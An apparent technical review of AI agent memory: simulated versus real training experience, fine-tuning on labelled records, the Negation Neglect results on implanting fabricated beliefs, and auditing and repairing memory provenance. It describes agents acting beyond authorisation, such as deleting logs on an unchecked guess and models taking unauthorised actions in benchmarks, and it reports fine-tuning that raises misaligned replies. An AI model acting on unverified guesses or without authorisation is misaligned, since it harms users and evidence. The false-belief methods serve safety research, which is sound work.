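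*DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to MBPO. It trains its simulator on real browsing, starts simulated attempts from real pages, limits them to five steps, and randomly replaces half of them with real expert attempts. The resulting agent solved 31.0% of WebArena tasks, compared with 26.7% for the best competing method. An agent that used a simulator only to look ahead before each action solved 22.4%, which suggests that agents do worse when they discard simulated experience after each decision.

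Agents that trained only on simulated attempts tended to do worse than agents that imitated recorded ones. Agents did much better when about 40% of their training attempts were real, and adding more real attempts brought little further gain. The real attempts were expert demonstrations, so the improvement may come partly from better examples, not only from accurate web pages.

Success peaked at simulations of four to five steps, and the simulator's error rates help explain why. About 64% of actions changed only part of a page, and the simulator's predictions for these matched reality 97% of the time. The other 36% led to a new page, and about 12% of those predictions were completely wrong. Although the two measures differ, together they suggest that roughly 94% of steps were predicted accurately. At that rate, about 72% of five-step simulations and 52% of ten-step ones would contain no serious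 error.

The quality of the simulator also matters. When Ding and colleagues replaced their trained simulator with a general-purpose model, success on WebArena fell from 31.0% to 20.9%. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such simulators, describes a common failure called hallucination drift, in which simulated responses become less and less realistic as the agent explores situations absent from the simulator's training data. The survey also reports that simulated practice beat real practice on one set of office tasks, possibly because the simulated responses were more consistent.

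### Correcting simulated scores with real ones

The clearest evidence for labelling comes from agents that write programs for machine-learning competitions. Running each program to find its score takes a lot of computing time. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, have a language model predict most of the scores instead. They describe each prediction as:

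simulated score = true score + bias + noise

Averaging over many predictions reduces noise but not bias. In the researchers' analysis, training only on simulated scores leaves an error that depends on the bias, and further training cannot remove it.

Their method, WMRL, therefore obtains both a real and a simulated score for about 10% of the groups of attempts. From these pairs, the software learns how to convert simulated scores. If programs with a simulated score of 0.9 really score 0.6 on average, it replaces 0.9 with 0.6. It then gives groups with real scores more weight than the others:

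weight of real groups = 1 + current error / error after warm-up

Both errors are average squared differences between the converted and the real scores. The weight starts at about 2 and rises to 4 if the error triples, so the method relies more on real results when the simulator becomes less reliable. A fixed mixing ratio can't make this adjustment.

The table shows the average percentiles that agents of two sizes reached on human leaderboards, for tasks they had not trained on. MLE-Dojo and DSBench are sets of competitions.

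| Scores used in training | 4B, MLE-Dojo | 4B, DSBench | 9B, MLE-Dojo | 9B, DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 15.2 | 25.7 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Simulated only | 12.9 | 23.1 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Both, uncorrected | 13.5 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| Both, corrected | 16.4 | 28.8 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

The last two rows used the same proportions of real and simulated scores. Without correction, the mixture did worse than real scores alone in every column, and with correction it did better. Training also took less than a third of the computing time that real scores required. The software could find and correct the bias only because it had recorded which scores were real.

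### Practising in an invented world

Simulation can also teach an agent false facts. If a model imitates a real search engine, it may invent a plausible article about a real company, and the agent may later believe it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) avoids this by simulating searches in fictional worlds, such as one where 430 people have moved to Mars. The agent can't answer from what it already knows, so it has to learn to search, and the answers it finds don't describe anything real.

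The skill transferred to real searches. On WideSearch, a benchmark that asks agents to fill in tables with information from the web, the score rose from 34.0 to 50.3. Training with a live search engine instead raised it to 45.6. These tests measured only how well the agent searched, so they don't show whether it still treated any of the fiction as fact. One invented world included a ranking of phones from 2029 with real brand names, and an agent that saved such a ranking to memory would need to label it as fictional.

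The agent also picked up habits that suited its simulator. The simulator was designed to leave details out of its search results, and the agent learned to open more full pages, going from 2.5 to 4.0 per task. The agent that trained on the live engine learned to open fewer, going from 2.5 to 1.5, because real search results often contained enough information. Opening more pages may have helped on this benchmark, but an agent could also learn a useless habit from an accidental quirk in its simulator.

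Ordinary simulation brought no meaningful gain in a different set of tasks involving software tools. The score on one benchmark fell from 32.4 to 31.5, but rose to 36.1 when the researchers gave the simulator detailed instructions about the hidden state of each environment and the errors it should produce.

### When to rely on a simulation

There are strong reasons to mix simulated and real experience when the aim is to learn a skill. Agents that practiced in simulation and then took a few thousand real steps often achieved more than agents given 80,000 real steps alone, and corrected simulated scores improved on real scores at a fraction of the cost. Banning simulated experience from training would give up these gains. Mixing is much harder to justify when the agent is estimating how often something works or recording what happened, because simulated successes don't change the number of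 real ones.

Simulation is most useful when the simulator has learned from the same kind of environment, the simulated sequences are short, and real results are available to check it. It is least reliable when the outcome depends on what others do. Ni, Liu and colleagues tested this with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move at the same time, in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026). A trained model predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time when it received every player's orders, but only 20.8% when it received one player's. In phases with a lot of interaction, accuracy with one player's orders was 1.8%, about the same as for a program that assumed the other players did nothing. The models also overestimated how often plans would succeed. Ni and colleagues still found that imagined games could help an agent learn to play.

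The backup server is also a shared environment, so a simulation may correctly predict how much space deleting logs would free, but not that a colleague will start a large download at midnight. The agent can still use the simulation to decide which repair to test first, preferably on a copy of the system. The agent's memory should store the real and simulated counts separately, along with the simulator's version and assumptions. After a real attempt, the software should update only the real count and compare the result with the prediction to measure how reliable the simulator is.

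## Fine-tuning on stored records without losing their labels

An agent with an external memory can retrieve an old guess together with its label. Some designs also fine-tune the model on the stored records, which means training it further to change its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The agent can then use what it has learned without searching for it, but the weights have no separate field that records where each piece of information came from. If the model learns the guess "the disk was full" and repeats it from its own knowledge, software can no longer filter the guess out or trace it to a write error.

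### From records to training text

*From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes systems that use the external store as a cache and periodically compress its contents into the model's weights. The system in *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) trains its planning model on recent questions, trajectories and results, then selectively clears the stored memories. Clearing a record also deletes any label on it.

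Training adjusts a model's weights so that each token in a text becomes more probable after the tokens before it. A label stored in a database field isn't part of that text, so whoever prepares the text must either drop the label or put it into words, such as "The following is an unchecked guess."

The field is easy to drop without noticing. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) mentions earlier methods in which a model writes questions and answers about a conversation as training data. From the backup notes, such a model could write "Why did the backup fail? The disk was full." The consolidation instructions in *Use and Disuse* (2026) call for knowledge written "directly about its subject rather than about the Assistant changing, discovering, or learning it". Like MemIR's instruction to write down the underlying fact, these instructions could remove the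 words "the agent guessed that".

In *ENGRAM*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) store the source and outcome of every record. Their software uses these fields to select examples, then trains the model to produce the recorded action in the recorded situation. This keeps the model from learning an agent's speculation as a statement, but the model can still learn actions the agent took because of that speculation, such as deleting logs before a backup that happened to succeed.

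### Negation Neglect

Turning the label into words helps only if the model learns the words along with the claim. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Negation Neglect*. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level Python textbook. For each claim, they generated thousands of varied documents that treated it as true. They then added several sentences before and after each document, warning that the story was fabricated and that nobody should believe it.

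They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on each claim and asked it 50 questions about that claim. The questions were of four types, some designed to reveal whether the model was just repeating a phrase. "Belief" is the share of answers in which the model treated the claim as true.

| Condition | Average belief |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.5% |
| Annotated documents in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 15.3% |
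| Fine-tuned on documents with warnings and the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Fine-tuned on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Fine-tuned on documents without warnings | 92.4% |

The warnings lowered belief by less than four percentage points. Belief was similarly high with a warning immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. The model could understand the warnings, since it mostly rejected the claims when it read the same documents in its prompt. Corrections, such as naming the sprinter who really won, lowered belief more than warnings did, but they helped least with the most plausible claims.

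Only changing the sentences themselves worked well. For two of the claims, the researchers generated new documents that put the denial inside the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". Belief was then 0% for one claim and 7% for the other, which was that an invented man named Brennan Holloway was a dentist. The model denied this in open conversation but still tended to write "dentist" when filling a gap in a sentence, because thousands of documents saying that Holloway was not a dentist had linked his name to the profession. When the researchers excluded words about dentistry from the training signal, belief fell to 1.6%.

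The researchers also tried four milder kinds of label, including ones saying that a claim was fictional or had a 3% probability of being true, and these failed too. In a smaller Qwen model, average belief in the claims rose from 12% to more than 97% with each kind. They also found the effect in GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5. In one model the effect extended to behaviour. The model misbehaved about as much after training on conversations labelled as examples of what not to do as it did after training on the same conversations without the label. Not all of the other models showed this.

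### Why the warnings fail

Mayne and colleagues argue that training favours solutions in which the model believes the claim. To test this, they trained a model on annotated documents about an invented eruption of Vesuvius in 2015, together with 150 questions and answers that denied it. The model learned to deny the eruption, and it was as good at predicting new documents of the same kind as a model trained without the denials. So a model can fit the documents while rejecting the claim. But when the researchers removed the denials and continued training the model on the annotated documents, it quickly came to believe in the eruption again. They don't know why training favours these solutions.

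The main objection is that language models have trained on a lot of fiction and don't take it for fact. If they ignored labels, they should think that Harry Potter is real. The researchers replied that many other texts describe Harry Potter as a series of books and films, so a model doesn't depend on a label attached to the story. They also recalled an unpublished experiment in which half of the documents asserted a claim and half denied it within the sentence. Belief in the more far-fetched claims ended near zero.

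They also suggested that models have seen too few documents with separate warnings to learn what such warnings mean, although a small attempt to teach them had mixed or negative results. One of the researchers described a contrary case in which Kimi K2.5 was trained on reports that an earthquake had destroyed San Francisco in 2023. The model often mentioned the event in its reasoning and then dismissed it as the plot of a film. A model may therefore identify a claim as fiction when it can connect the claim to a story it has already learned.

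The objection is a good reason not to assume that the effect is as strong in a model's original training, which mixes billions of documents. It is less reassuring about an agent's memory. A full disk doesn't resemble any famous film, and there are no other documents about last night's backup to correct the guess.

### How far this applies to agents

No published experiment appears to have fine-tuned a model on an agent's own labelled guesses, so applying Negation Neglect to agent memory is an inference. The two situations differ in important ways. Labelling a claim as a guess means that nobody has checked it, which is weaker than labelling it false. An agent may also have only three notes about a failure, rather than thousands of documents.

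Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, suggests that fine-tuning on a few texts can be enough for a model to lose their labels. Penman trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on invented people and things it could not have known about. For each one, the model saw a paragraph and five paraphrases during 20 training steps. Even when annotations marked the texts as fictional, the model treated the content as false in only 1% of answers about invented novelists and 12% of answers about a broader set of inventions. Penman used a high learning rate, which changes the weights more at each step, so gentler training on a few notes may have less effect.

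There is also evidence that models can learn which labels to trust. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) marked each statement with one of two random strings. In the first round of training, statements with one string always agreed with a set of questions and answers, and statements with the other never did. In the second round, the model absorbed new statements more readily when they carried the reliable string.

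The difference was small, and on one test the model did better with a string it had never seen, which the researchers could not explain. For an agent's labels to work this way, its training data would first have to contain many guesses and observations, along with evidence of which turned out to be right, since the word "guess" alone would not be enough.

### Excluding generated records

The most direct precaution is to train only on observed records. Software can select these by their origin field while they are still in the database. It should also exclude summaries derived from a guess and user messages that only repeat what the agent told the user.

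This gives up useful material, because plans, explanations and simulated attempts can all teach a skill. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) has a model generate synthetic examples for its own training, called "dreams", and keeps those most likely to improve its performance. But an example selected for usefulness can still contain a false statement about the past.

Fine-tuning on false records may also harm a model's behaviour on topics the records don't cover. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned a model on wrong answers to mathematics problems. As the answers became more obviously wrong, the share of harmful or otherwise misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% to more than 60%. The effect was largest when the model still internally favoured the true answer. A private guess about a disk probably carries less of this risk than a stored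 record that contradicts general knowledge, because the guess doesn't conflict with anything the model has learned.

Repeated training on generated text can also cause model collapse, in which successive models lose rare details and their output becomes less varied. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites several studies in which accumulating real data, instead of replacing it with synthetic data, reduced the problem, and under some conditions accumulation provably prevents it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves for a simple statistical model that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data completely replaces real data, but finds that keeping even 1% real data changes this result. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, which is a different failure from getting worse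 with each generation. According to *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), the proofs that accumulation prevents collapse depend on the real dataset continuing to grow, and adding synthetic data to a fixed one has led to cumulative decline. A single round of training on synthetic text need not cause collapse, and *It's All Training* (2026) describes usable small models trained only on such text. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the known remedies require control of the training loop, knowledge of the generator, or labels. An agent that preserves provenance has the labels, and its new observations can keep the real dataset growing.

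### Putting the qualification inside the claim

The text of a generated record used for training should be true even without its heading. A designer could write "The cause of the write error is unknown, because the agent never checked the free space" instead of putting "Unchecked guess:" before "The disk was full at 02:00". The experiments with denials inside the sentence support this approach, though they tested only two claims and only flat denials. The wording "the agent guessed that the disk was full" still contains the words of the claim, and nobody has shown that it works as well.

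*It's All Training* offers some evidence that models can learn uncertainty attached to individual claims. Its synthetic training texts include reasoning with each claim marked as confident or uncertain. When their own reasoning contained mostly uncertain markers, all four models tested stated fewer facts, and three were less accurate. The largest model's factual precision score was 0.50 with mostly confident markers and 0.41 with mostly uncertain ones. The test did not measure whether a model would later repeat a claim that its training text had marked as doubtful.

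Training on an accurate sentence can still teach a model an association, as happened with "dentist". A model trained on many notes saying that nobody had confirmed a full disk might suggest a full disk first when the next backup fails. If the lesson doesn't need the suspected cause, leaving it out of the training text avoids this.

### Excluding words from the training signal

A designer can also keep the guess in the text but stop the model from learning to write it. Training minimises a loss, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text:

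loss = −Σ mᵢ × log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Here xᵢ is a token, p is the probability the model gave it, and mᵢ is normally 1. Setting mᵢ to 0 masks the token, which means the model still receives it as input but isn't trained to predict it.

In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tested masking with a one-billion-parameter model and texts about invented authors. They masked only the invented authors' names.

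| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| All words | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |

The untrained model often copied names from the questions. With masking, the model rarely wrote a name but still learned much of what the remaining words said about the author. The experiment aimed for this, but in an agent's memory it would let masked information leak into training. If software masks the guess "the disk was full" but leaves "so the agent deleted the old logs to make room", the remaining words still teach the model that space was the problem. The mask has to cover everything that depends on the guess, which software can find only if the record lists its assumptions.

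Another possibility is to state the guess in a masked prompt and train on the text that follows. The model can then predict the text from the prompt, so it relies less on storing the claim in its weights. Mayne and colleagues reported a short unpublished experiment in which a masked paragraph describing the claim prevented all belief in it, even though the model trained on complete documents asserting the claim.

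In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put a false fact in a masked tag before each document. At the lowest of three learning rates, training increased the model's belief in the fact only when the tag was present, but at both higher rates the model also believed it without the tag.

The training was meant to make the model accept whatever the tag contained, and it largely did. After training on ten thousand facts, Qwen3-8B treated new false facts in the tag as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple questions, up from 9% before. A designer who used this format for guesses could therefore keep them out of the weights but still make the model more likely to treat guesses it retrieves later as fact.

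### Changing how the model learns from a label

Penman's own solution changes the training step instead of annotating the documents. A small network, trained in advance, edits each weight update so that the model learns the content as fictional. The model then treated the content as false in 76% to 94% of its answers, depending on the set of documents. It retained what the documents said, and its scores on general tests did not fall.

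A simpler technique worked at least as well on the two sets of documents where Penman tried it. One copy of the model reads the documents with an explanation that they are fictional and answers questions about them. A second copy learns to match those answers while it trains on the documents. The second copy treated the claims as false in 95% of answers on one set and 100% on the other. This technique needs new questions for every subject, whereas the additional network works on documents it has not seen. But training that network took about 190 hours of processor time on high-end chips, and each kind of label needs its own network. Penman tested only one small model, and the network fails if later training uses a lower learning rate.

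O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, instead taught a model what a new label meant before using it. They first trained the model on documents explaining that AI systems behave badly only in a special "quarantine" context, then on risky advice marked with that label. Without the label, the model gave bad advice in 21% of answers to similar questions, compared with 49% for a model that had not learned what the label meant. The separation was incomplete, since prompts resembling the training prompts brought the behaviour back, and the results did not carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model. The experiment tested behaviour rather than beliefs, so it doesn't show that a label can confine a belief about a disk.

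### Keeping guesses in external memory

The remaining option is to leave guesses out of training and let the agent retrieve them with their labels. Models use labels in a prompt imperfectly, but the difference between 15.3% and 88.6% belief suggests they use them far better there than in training.

Beliefs from a prompt are also easier to dislodge than beliefs from fine-tuning. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning on generated documents, then challenged it. In one test, they told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and asked what it really believed. Its belief in the false facts fell substantially when they came from the prompt, but only slightly when they came from fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models also tended to hold their position in a debate with another model, except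 about obviously false claims such as a changed law of gravity. An agent's wrong guesses are usually plausible, so they are the kind of false belief that is hardest to remove after fine-tuning.

An agent can use external memory and still be fine-tuned on other records, and Yang and colleagues offer a way to combine the two. After training, their software compares the fine-tuned model without retrieved memories to the original model with them. It removes a skill's records from retrieval only if the fine-tuned model scores above a fixed minimum and no more than a chosen margin below the original. This preserved performance better than removing records immediately after training.

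The test compares actions and answers with those from successful attempts, so it can't detect a false belief that was also present in those attempts. A designer could add questions about facts that the agent never established. If the fine-tuned model answers "Why did the backup fail?" with "The disk was full" when it has no access to memory, the guess has entered the new weights, and the software should not deploy them. The software should keep the original records in an archive even after the agent stops retrieving them, because only those records still contain the label.

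## Auditing a memory and repairing it

An archive of labelled records is useful only if most of the labels are right. An auditor can estimate how often the labels are wrong by tracing a sample of records back to the raw log, which is the complete history of tool results, user messages and model outputs. The agent should be able to add to this log but not edit it.

### Comparing labels with the log

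An audit can follow four steps:

1. Draw records at random from the whole store, including those the agent rarely retrieves.
2. Split records that make more than one claim. "The disk was full and deleting logs fixed it" makes two.
3. Without looking at the stored label, search the log for the entry that first established each claim. If no tool result or user message supports the claim, count it as generated.
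4. Write down the true origin beside the stored label.

The first source of a claim matters because claims get repeated. A user who reads the agent's guess may reply "so the disk was full", but that reply is not a new observation of the disk. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule, basing a claim's label on the source that established it rather than on whoever repeated it last.

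Suppose the auditor traces 200 claims and gets these counts:

| True origin | Labelled observed | Labelled generated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Generated | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 162 | 38 | 200 |

Two error rates follow from the ten generated claims with the wrong label:

share of generated claims that leaked = 10 / 40 = 25%

share of "observed" labels that are wrong = 10 / 162 ≈ 6.2%

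The first rate measures the software that assigns the labels, which marks one generated claim in four as "observed". The second measures the risk of trusting a record labelled "observed", and it depends on how much the agent writes. If a later sample contained 40 observed claims and 160 generated ones, the same error rates would put the label "observed" on 38 observed claims and 40 generated ones. The leak rate would still be 25%, but 51% of the "observed" labels would now be wrong. The overall accuracy of 91% in the table doesn't show either problem.

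The eight observed claims labelled as generated matter too, because the agent may ignore real evidence.

A sample of this size gives only rough estimates. The 95% interval is about 14% to 40% for the leak rate and about 3% to 11% for the rate of wrong "observed" labels. An auditor who samples one label more heavily has to scale the counts to match that label's share of the store before calculating either rate.

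### Why correct answers can hide the fault

An agent can answer correctly even when its memory is badly labelled. A guess stored as an observation may happen to be true, nobody may ask about it, or other records may supply the right answer. In *MemDoctor*, distorting a stored fact raised the share of wrong answers by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory contained the fact, but by only 10 points when another record or image did.

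*HaluMem* therefore scores extraction, updating and answering separately, using long conversations between an assistant and 20 simulated users. In some conversations, the assistant mentions something false that resembles a real memory, and the user doesn't confirm it. The share of these remarks that a system keeps out of memory is the benchmark's closest measure of whether the system separates sources. The table shows percentages for the shorter version of the benchmark.

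| System | Facts extracted | Stored entries accurate | Unconfirmed remarks kept out | Updates correct | Answers correct | Answers wrong or invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 25.5 | 53.0 | 19.2 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 32.3 | 80.8 | 5.2 | 35.3 | 30.0 |
| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 44.9 | 62.1 | 67.2 | 15.2 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 60.8 | 51.8 | 16.4 | 54.1 | 22.2 |
| Zep | n/a | n/a | n/a | 47.3 | 55.5 | 21.9 |

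MemOS answered the most questions correctly but was the worst at keeping out the assistant's unconfirmed remarks. With longer histories, it kept out only 28.9% of them and still had the best answers. Memobase kept out the most, largely because it stored so little. Some of the researchers behind the benchmark also worked on MemOS.

In the 2025 scores, the rate of wrong updates was about 1% or less for every system, but most systems missed more than half of the updates they should have made. *MemReader* (2026) reports extracting about 97% of the facts and making about 95% of the updates correctly on the same benchmark. Neither figure measures whether a system keeps the assistant's own remarks out of memory.

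### Planting a hypothesis

An auditor can find out whether guesses turn into facts by planting one and following it. On a copy of the backup server with plenty of free space, the auditor could add the record "Unchecked guess: the disk was full at 02:00 because of 41 GB in the old-exports folder". The unusual detail makes the guess easy to find later. The auditor then runs consolidation, gives the agent several sessions of ordinary work, and reports another write error. Four questions show how far the guess has travelled:

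- Is it still in memory, and does its record still mark it as a guess?
- Does the agent's search retrieve it?
- Does the agent cite it as a fact?
- Does the agent act on it, for example by deleting logs?

The test also needs a control, because any change to a record can alter a model's later output. *MemDoctor* ran each test a second time with the record's sentences reordered but every fact intact. Of 267 wrong answers after planted errors, 209 became correct when the researchers restored only the original fact, and 3 stayed wrong. The other 55, about a fifth, were chance changes or also occurred in the control run. Without these checks, the researchers would have wrongly blamed the planted errors for those 55.

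In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon used a second model as a blind reader, which saw only the compressed memory and judged whether a claim appeared as a fact, appeared with a qualification, or was missing. Kwon wrote the same doubt either as a labelled field, such as "CERTAINTY: unverified", or as a remark in brackets. Under one tight length limit, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the doubt in 44% of cases with the field and 21% with the brackets. It turned the claim into a plain fact in 11% of cases with the field and 28% with the brackets, and dropped the claim in the rest.

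Auditors can also learn from Kwon's mistakes. A first experiment with ten claims about office work found a difference of only 3.7 percentage points between the two formats. With sixty claims of seven kinds, the difference was about 15 points on both models tested. An auditor should therefore plant dozens of hypotheses on varied subjects. Kwon's scoring program also wrongly counted doubt as lost when a reply listed two signs of it. In an early version of the experiment, this bug raised the apparent advantage of fields from 4.0 to 9.3 points. Reading some of the raw replies by hand can catch such errors.

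The absence of a hypothesis from memory doesn't show that the labels work. Zhan and colleagues tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions with seven models, using claims that the user had never endorsed. On average, the models dropped 74.0% of these claims, stored 17.8% with more authority than their source justified, and kept only 8.2% with their limits intact. When the researchers changed one set of instructions to require the models to keep the claim, the share stored with too much authority rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. Telling the models to preserve the source as well reduced it to 9.9%.

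### Swapping only the label

A correct label can still have no effect on what the agent does. To test for this, the auditor gives the agent the same record, "the disk was full at 02:00", labelled in some runs as the output of a disk check and in others as a guess, and keeps everything else the same. If the agent deletes logs equally often in both cases, it is ignoring the label.

Zhan and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 350 pairs of cases. Each pair shared the same claim and the same later task, but the user had stated the claim, and so authorised the action, in only one case. The table shows how often, on average, seven models took the action.

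| What the model received | Action not authorised | Action authorised |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim and a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with both | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The first row is a baseline, since the claim alone does not distinguish the two cases. The general warning made the models act less often but no more selectively. An auditor who counted only unauthorised actions would have mistaken this for an improvement. The correct label made the models much more selective, although GPT-5.4 mini still took 33.1% of the unauthorised actions.

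In a separate test that ran from writing the memory to acting on it, labels assigned by a model reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to none. Authorised actions stayed at about 40%, because labels can't restore claims that the memory never stored.

These labels concern permission rather than truth, so under the benchmark's policy even a correct tool result can't authorise a change on the user's behalf. The backup agent needs the opposite rule for facts about the disk, where a tool result should outweigh the user's impression. Its auditor can copy the benchmark's paired design but has to decide separately what each label should permit.

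### False memory in a broader sense

*Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (Tran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "false memory" to cover more than wrong labels. In the paper, a memory is a set of solved examples from which a model picks up a general idea of how to respond. The memory is false for a new task if following that idea earns much less reward there than on the remembered tasks, even if every stored example is true.

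Their method, FAME, looks for this problem before the model answers. It places the examples before a changed question and records the model's internal activity, h, at the point where the answer would begin. It does the same with an original question from the memory, leaving that question's own example out. It then averages the differences:

shift = average of (h with the changed question − h with the original question)

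The size of a shift isn't enough to identify a problem, because sometimes the model should change its response. If the old lesson should still apply, FAME flags a shift that leaves the region typical of the remembered examples. If the model should adapt, FAME flags a shift that doesn't go far enough towards the new answer.

The results below are AUROC values. Each is the probability that a randomly chosen false memory gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing gives 0.5. The controlled tests used a small Llama model, and the other benchmarks covered mathematics, code and general reasoning.

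| Failure | Example | Controlled tests | Other benchmarks | Does it concern origin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | A tag that marked only positive film reviews appears on a negative one | 0.92 to 0.97 | 0.79 to 0.86 | No |
| Environment shift | A skill learned on film reviews has to work on tweets | 0.87 | 0.86 | No |
| Knowledge conflict | The stored examples treat higher version numbers as older, contrary to the model's training | 0.76 | 0.72 | Partly |

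FAME beat the best alternative by 0.08 to 0.21 in the controlled tests and by 0.02 to 0.15 on the other benchmarks. The model's confidence was often similar for right answers and for wrong ones caused by false memory, so it was a poor guide to which answers were right. Comparing answers with known correct ones would still expose such errors, but a deployed agent seldom has correct answers to compare against.

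Only knowledge conflict involves a choice between sources, and those sources are memory and training rather than observation and imagination. A backup agent could correctly label ten real failures caused by full disks as observations, yet wrongly apply their lesson to a server with a failing drive. Conversely, a lucky guess stored as an observation could pass FAME's test. The method therefore complements an audit of origins. It also requires a set of suitable changed questions and access to the model's internal activity, so an auditor can't use it on a model available only through a company's interface.

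### Why deleting one note is not enough

Suppose the auditor finds the backup agent's leaked guess a month after the failure. By then, the agent and its software have used it in several places:

| Item | Based on | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Guess: the disk was full at 02:00 | The agent's reasoning | Withdraw it, but keep it in the archive |
| Summary: "the disk was full and deleting logs fixed it" | The guess, a simulated outcome and the write error | Rewrite it from the write error alone |
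| Rule: delete old logs after a write error | The summary | Withdraw it |
| Weekly job that deletes logs | The rule | Stop it |
| Tool output: 12 GB of logs deleted | A real command | Keep it, because the deletion happened |
| Message telling a second agent that the disk was full | The summary | Send a correction |
| Warning that the drive may be failing | The write error and a drive test | Keep it |

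Deleting the guess would leave the summary, the rule and the weekly job in place. The next write error would lead the agent to the same conclusion, and the job would keep destroying evidence even if nobody read the memory. The record of past deletions could also lead a model to infer the rule again.

A fuller repair starts by withdrawing the false record and everything derived from it, so that the agent can't use any of it in the meantime. The software then restores items that have enough independent support and rebuilds the rest from valid sources, starting with the items that others depend on. Someone also has to review the actions that the record influenced. Finally, the auditor repeats the original task in a new session to see whether the error returns.

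### How well repair by lineage works

In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after somebody deletes or corrects a source, or after a tool changes. Six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items available for use. Their own system left none, but only because it is designed to withdraw every item that the recorded links can reach.

Rebuilding was much harder than withdrawing. On a set of tool-use tasks, the system restored 22% to 45% of the items it classified as repairable, depending on the kind of change. On a second benchmark, it restored only 5% after deletions, because most of the affected items needed the deleted source.

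Losing even a few links can also leave many affected items in use, because the software can't reach anything beyond a missing link. When the researchers removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and removing 5% left 61.8%. These figures are close to what we would expect if the software had to follow 19 links in a row to reach an item. If each link survives with probability 0.99, the software reaches the item with probability 0.99¹⁹, or about 83%, and misses it about 17% of the time.

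Repairing the store doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests with a fine-tuned model, repairing the store raised the score for suppressing the withdrawn material only from 8.7% to 12.5%. Adding a method that changes the model's weights raised it to 86.4%.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tested repair methods after an agent had given a wrong answer. They identified the faulty memories for each method and counted how often the agent then answered correctly. They also repeated the last request in a new session to see whether the error returned.

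| Repair method | Correct after repair | Error returned later | Harmless memories kept | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all retrieved memories | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Let a model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Follow links and redo selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Follow links and redo nearly all steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

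The third column counts only cases that the method had first repaired. Redoing selected steps gave the most correct answers, but the error returned in about a quarter of the repaired cases. When the fault was an outdated record, the error returned in 78.1% of them. A correct answer straight after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the memory is sound.

The experiment provides little evidence about repairing derived memories. The software examined 143 and withdrew none, keeping 141 because each had some other support. Its test was lenient because a single unaffected source was enough to keep a memory, even if that source supported only part of it. By this standard, the backup agent could keep its false summary because the write error was real. An auditor should check the support for each claim in a memory.

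A gentler option is to leave derived records in place but flag them. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that marks a record for rechecking when something it depends on changes. The flag then prompts the model to recalculate. This suits a budget or a head count, but it is safer to withdraw a rule that deletes files.

Actions need separate treatment because software can't always undo them. *MemTX* (2026) revokes beliefs, quarantines summaries until it can rebuild them, and compensates for tool actions where possible. It records irreversible actions as effects that have already escaped. The backup team might restore deleted logs from another copy, but if no other copy exists, the memory should record which evidence is missing and why.

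### When nobody kept the lineage

If the raw log survives, an auditor can partly reconstruct the links. The log shows when the false record first appeared and which sessions retrieved it, so anything written afterwards in those sessions is suspect. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* recommends that when an agent produces a fabrication, the software should flag every memory entry from that session for checking and alert other agents that share the memory. This broad approach also catches many harmless records, so flagging is better than deletion.

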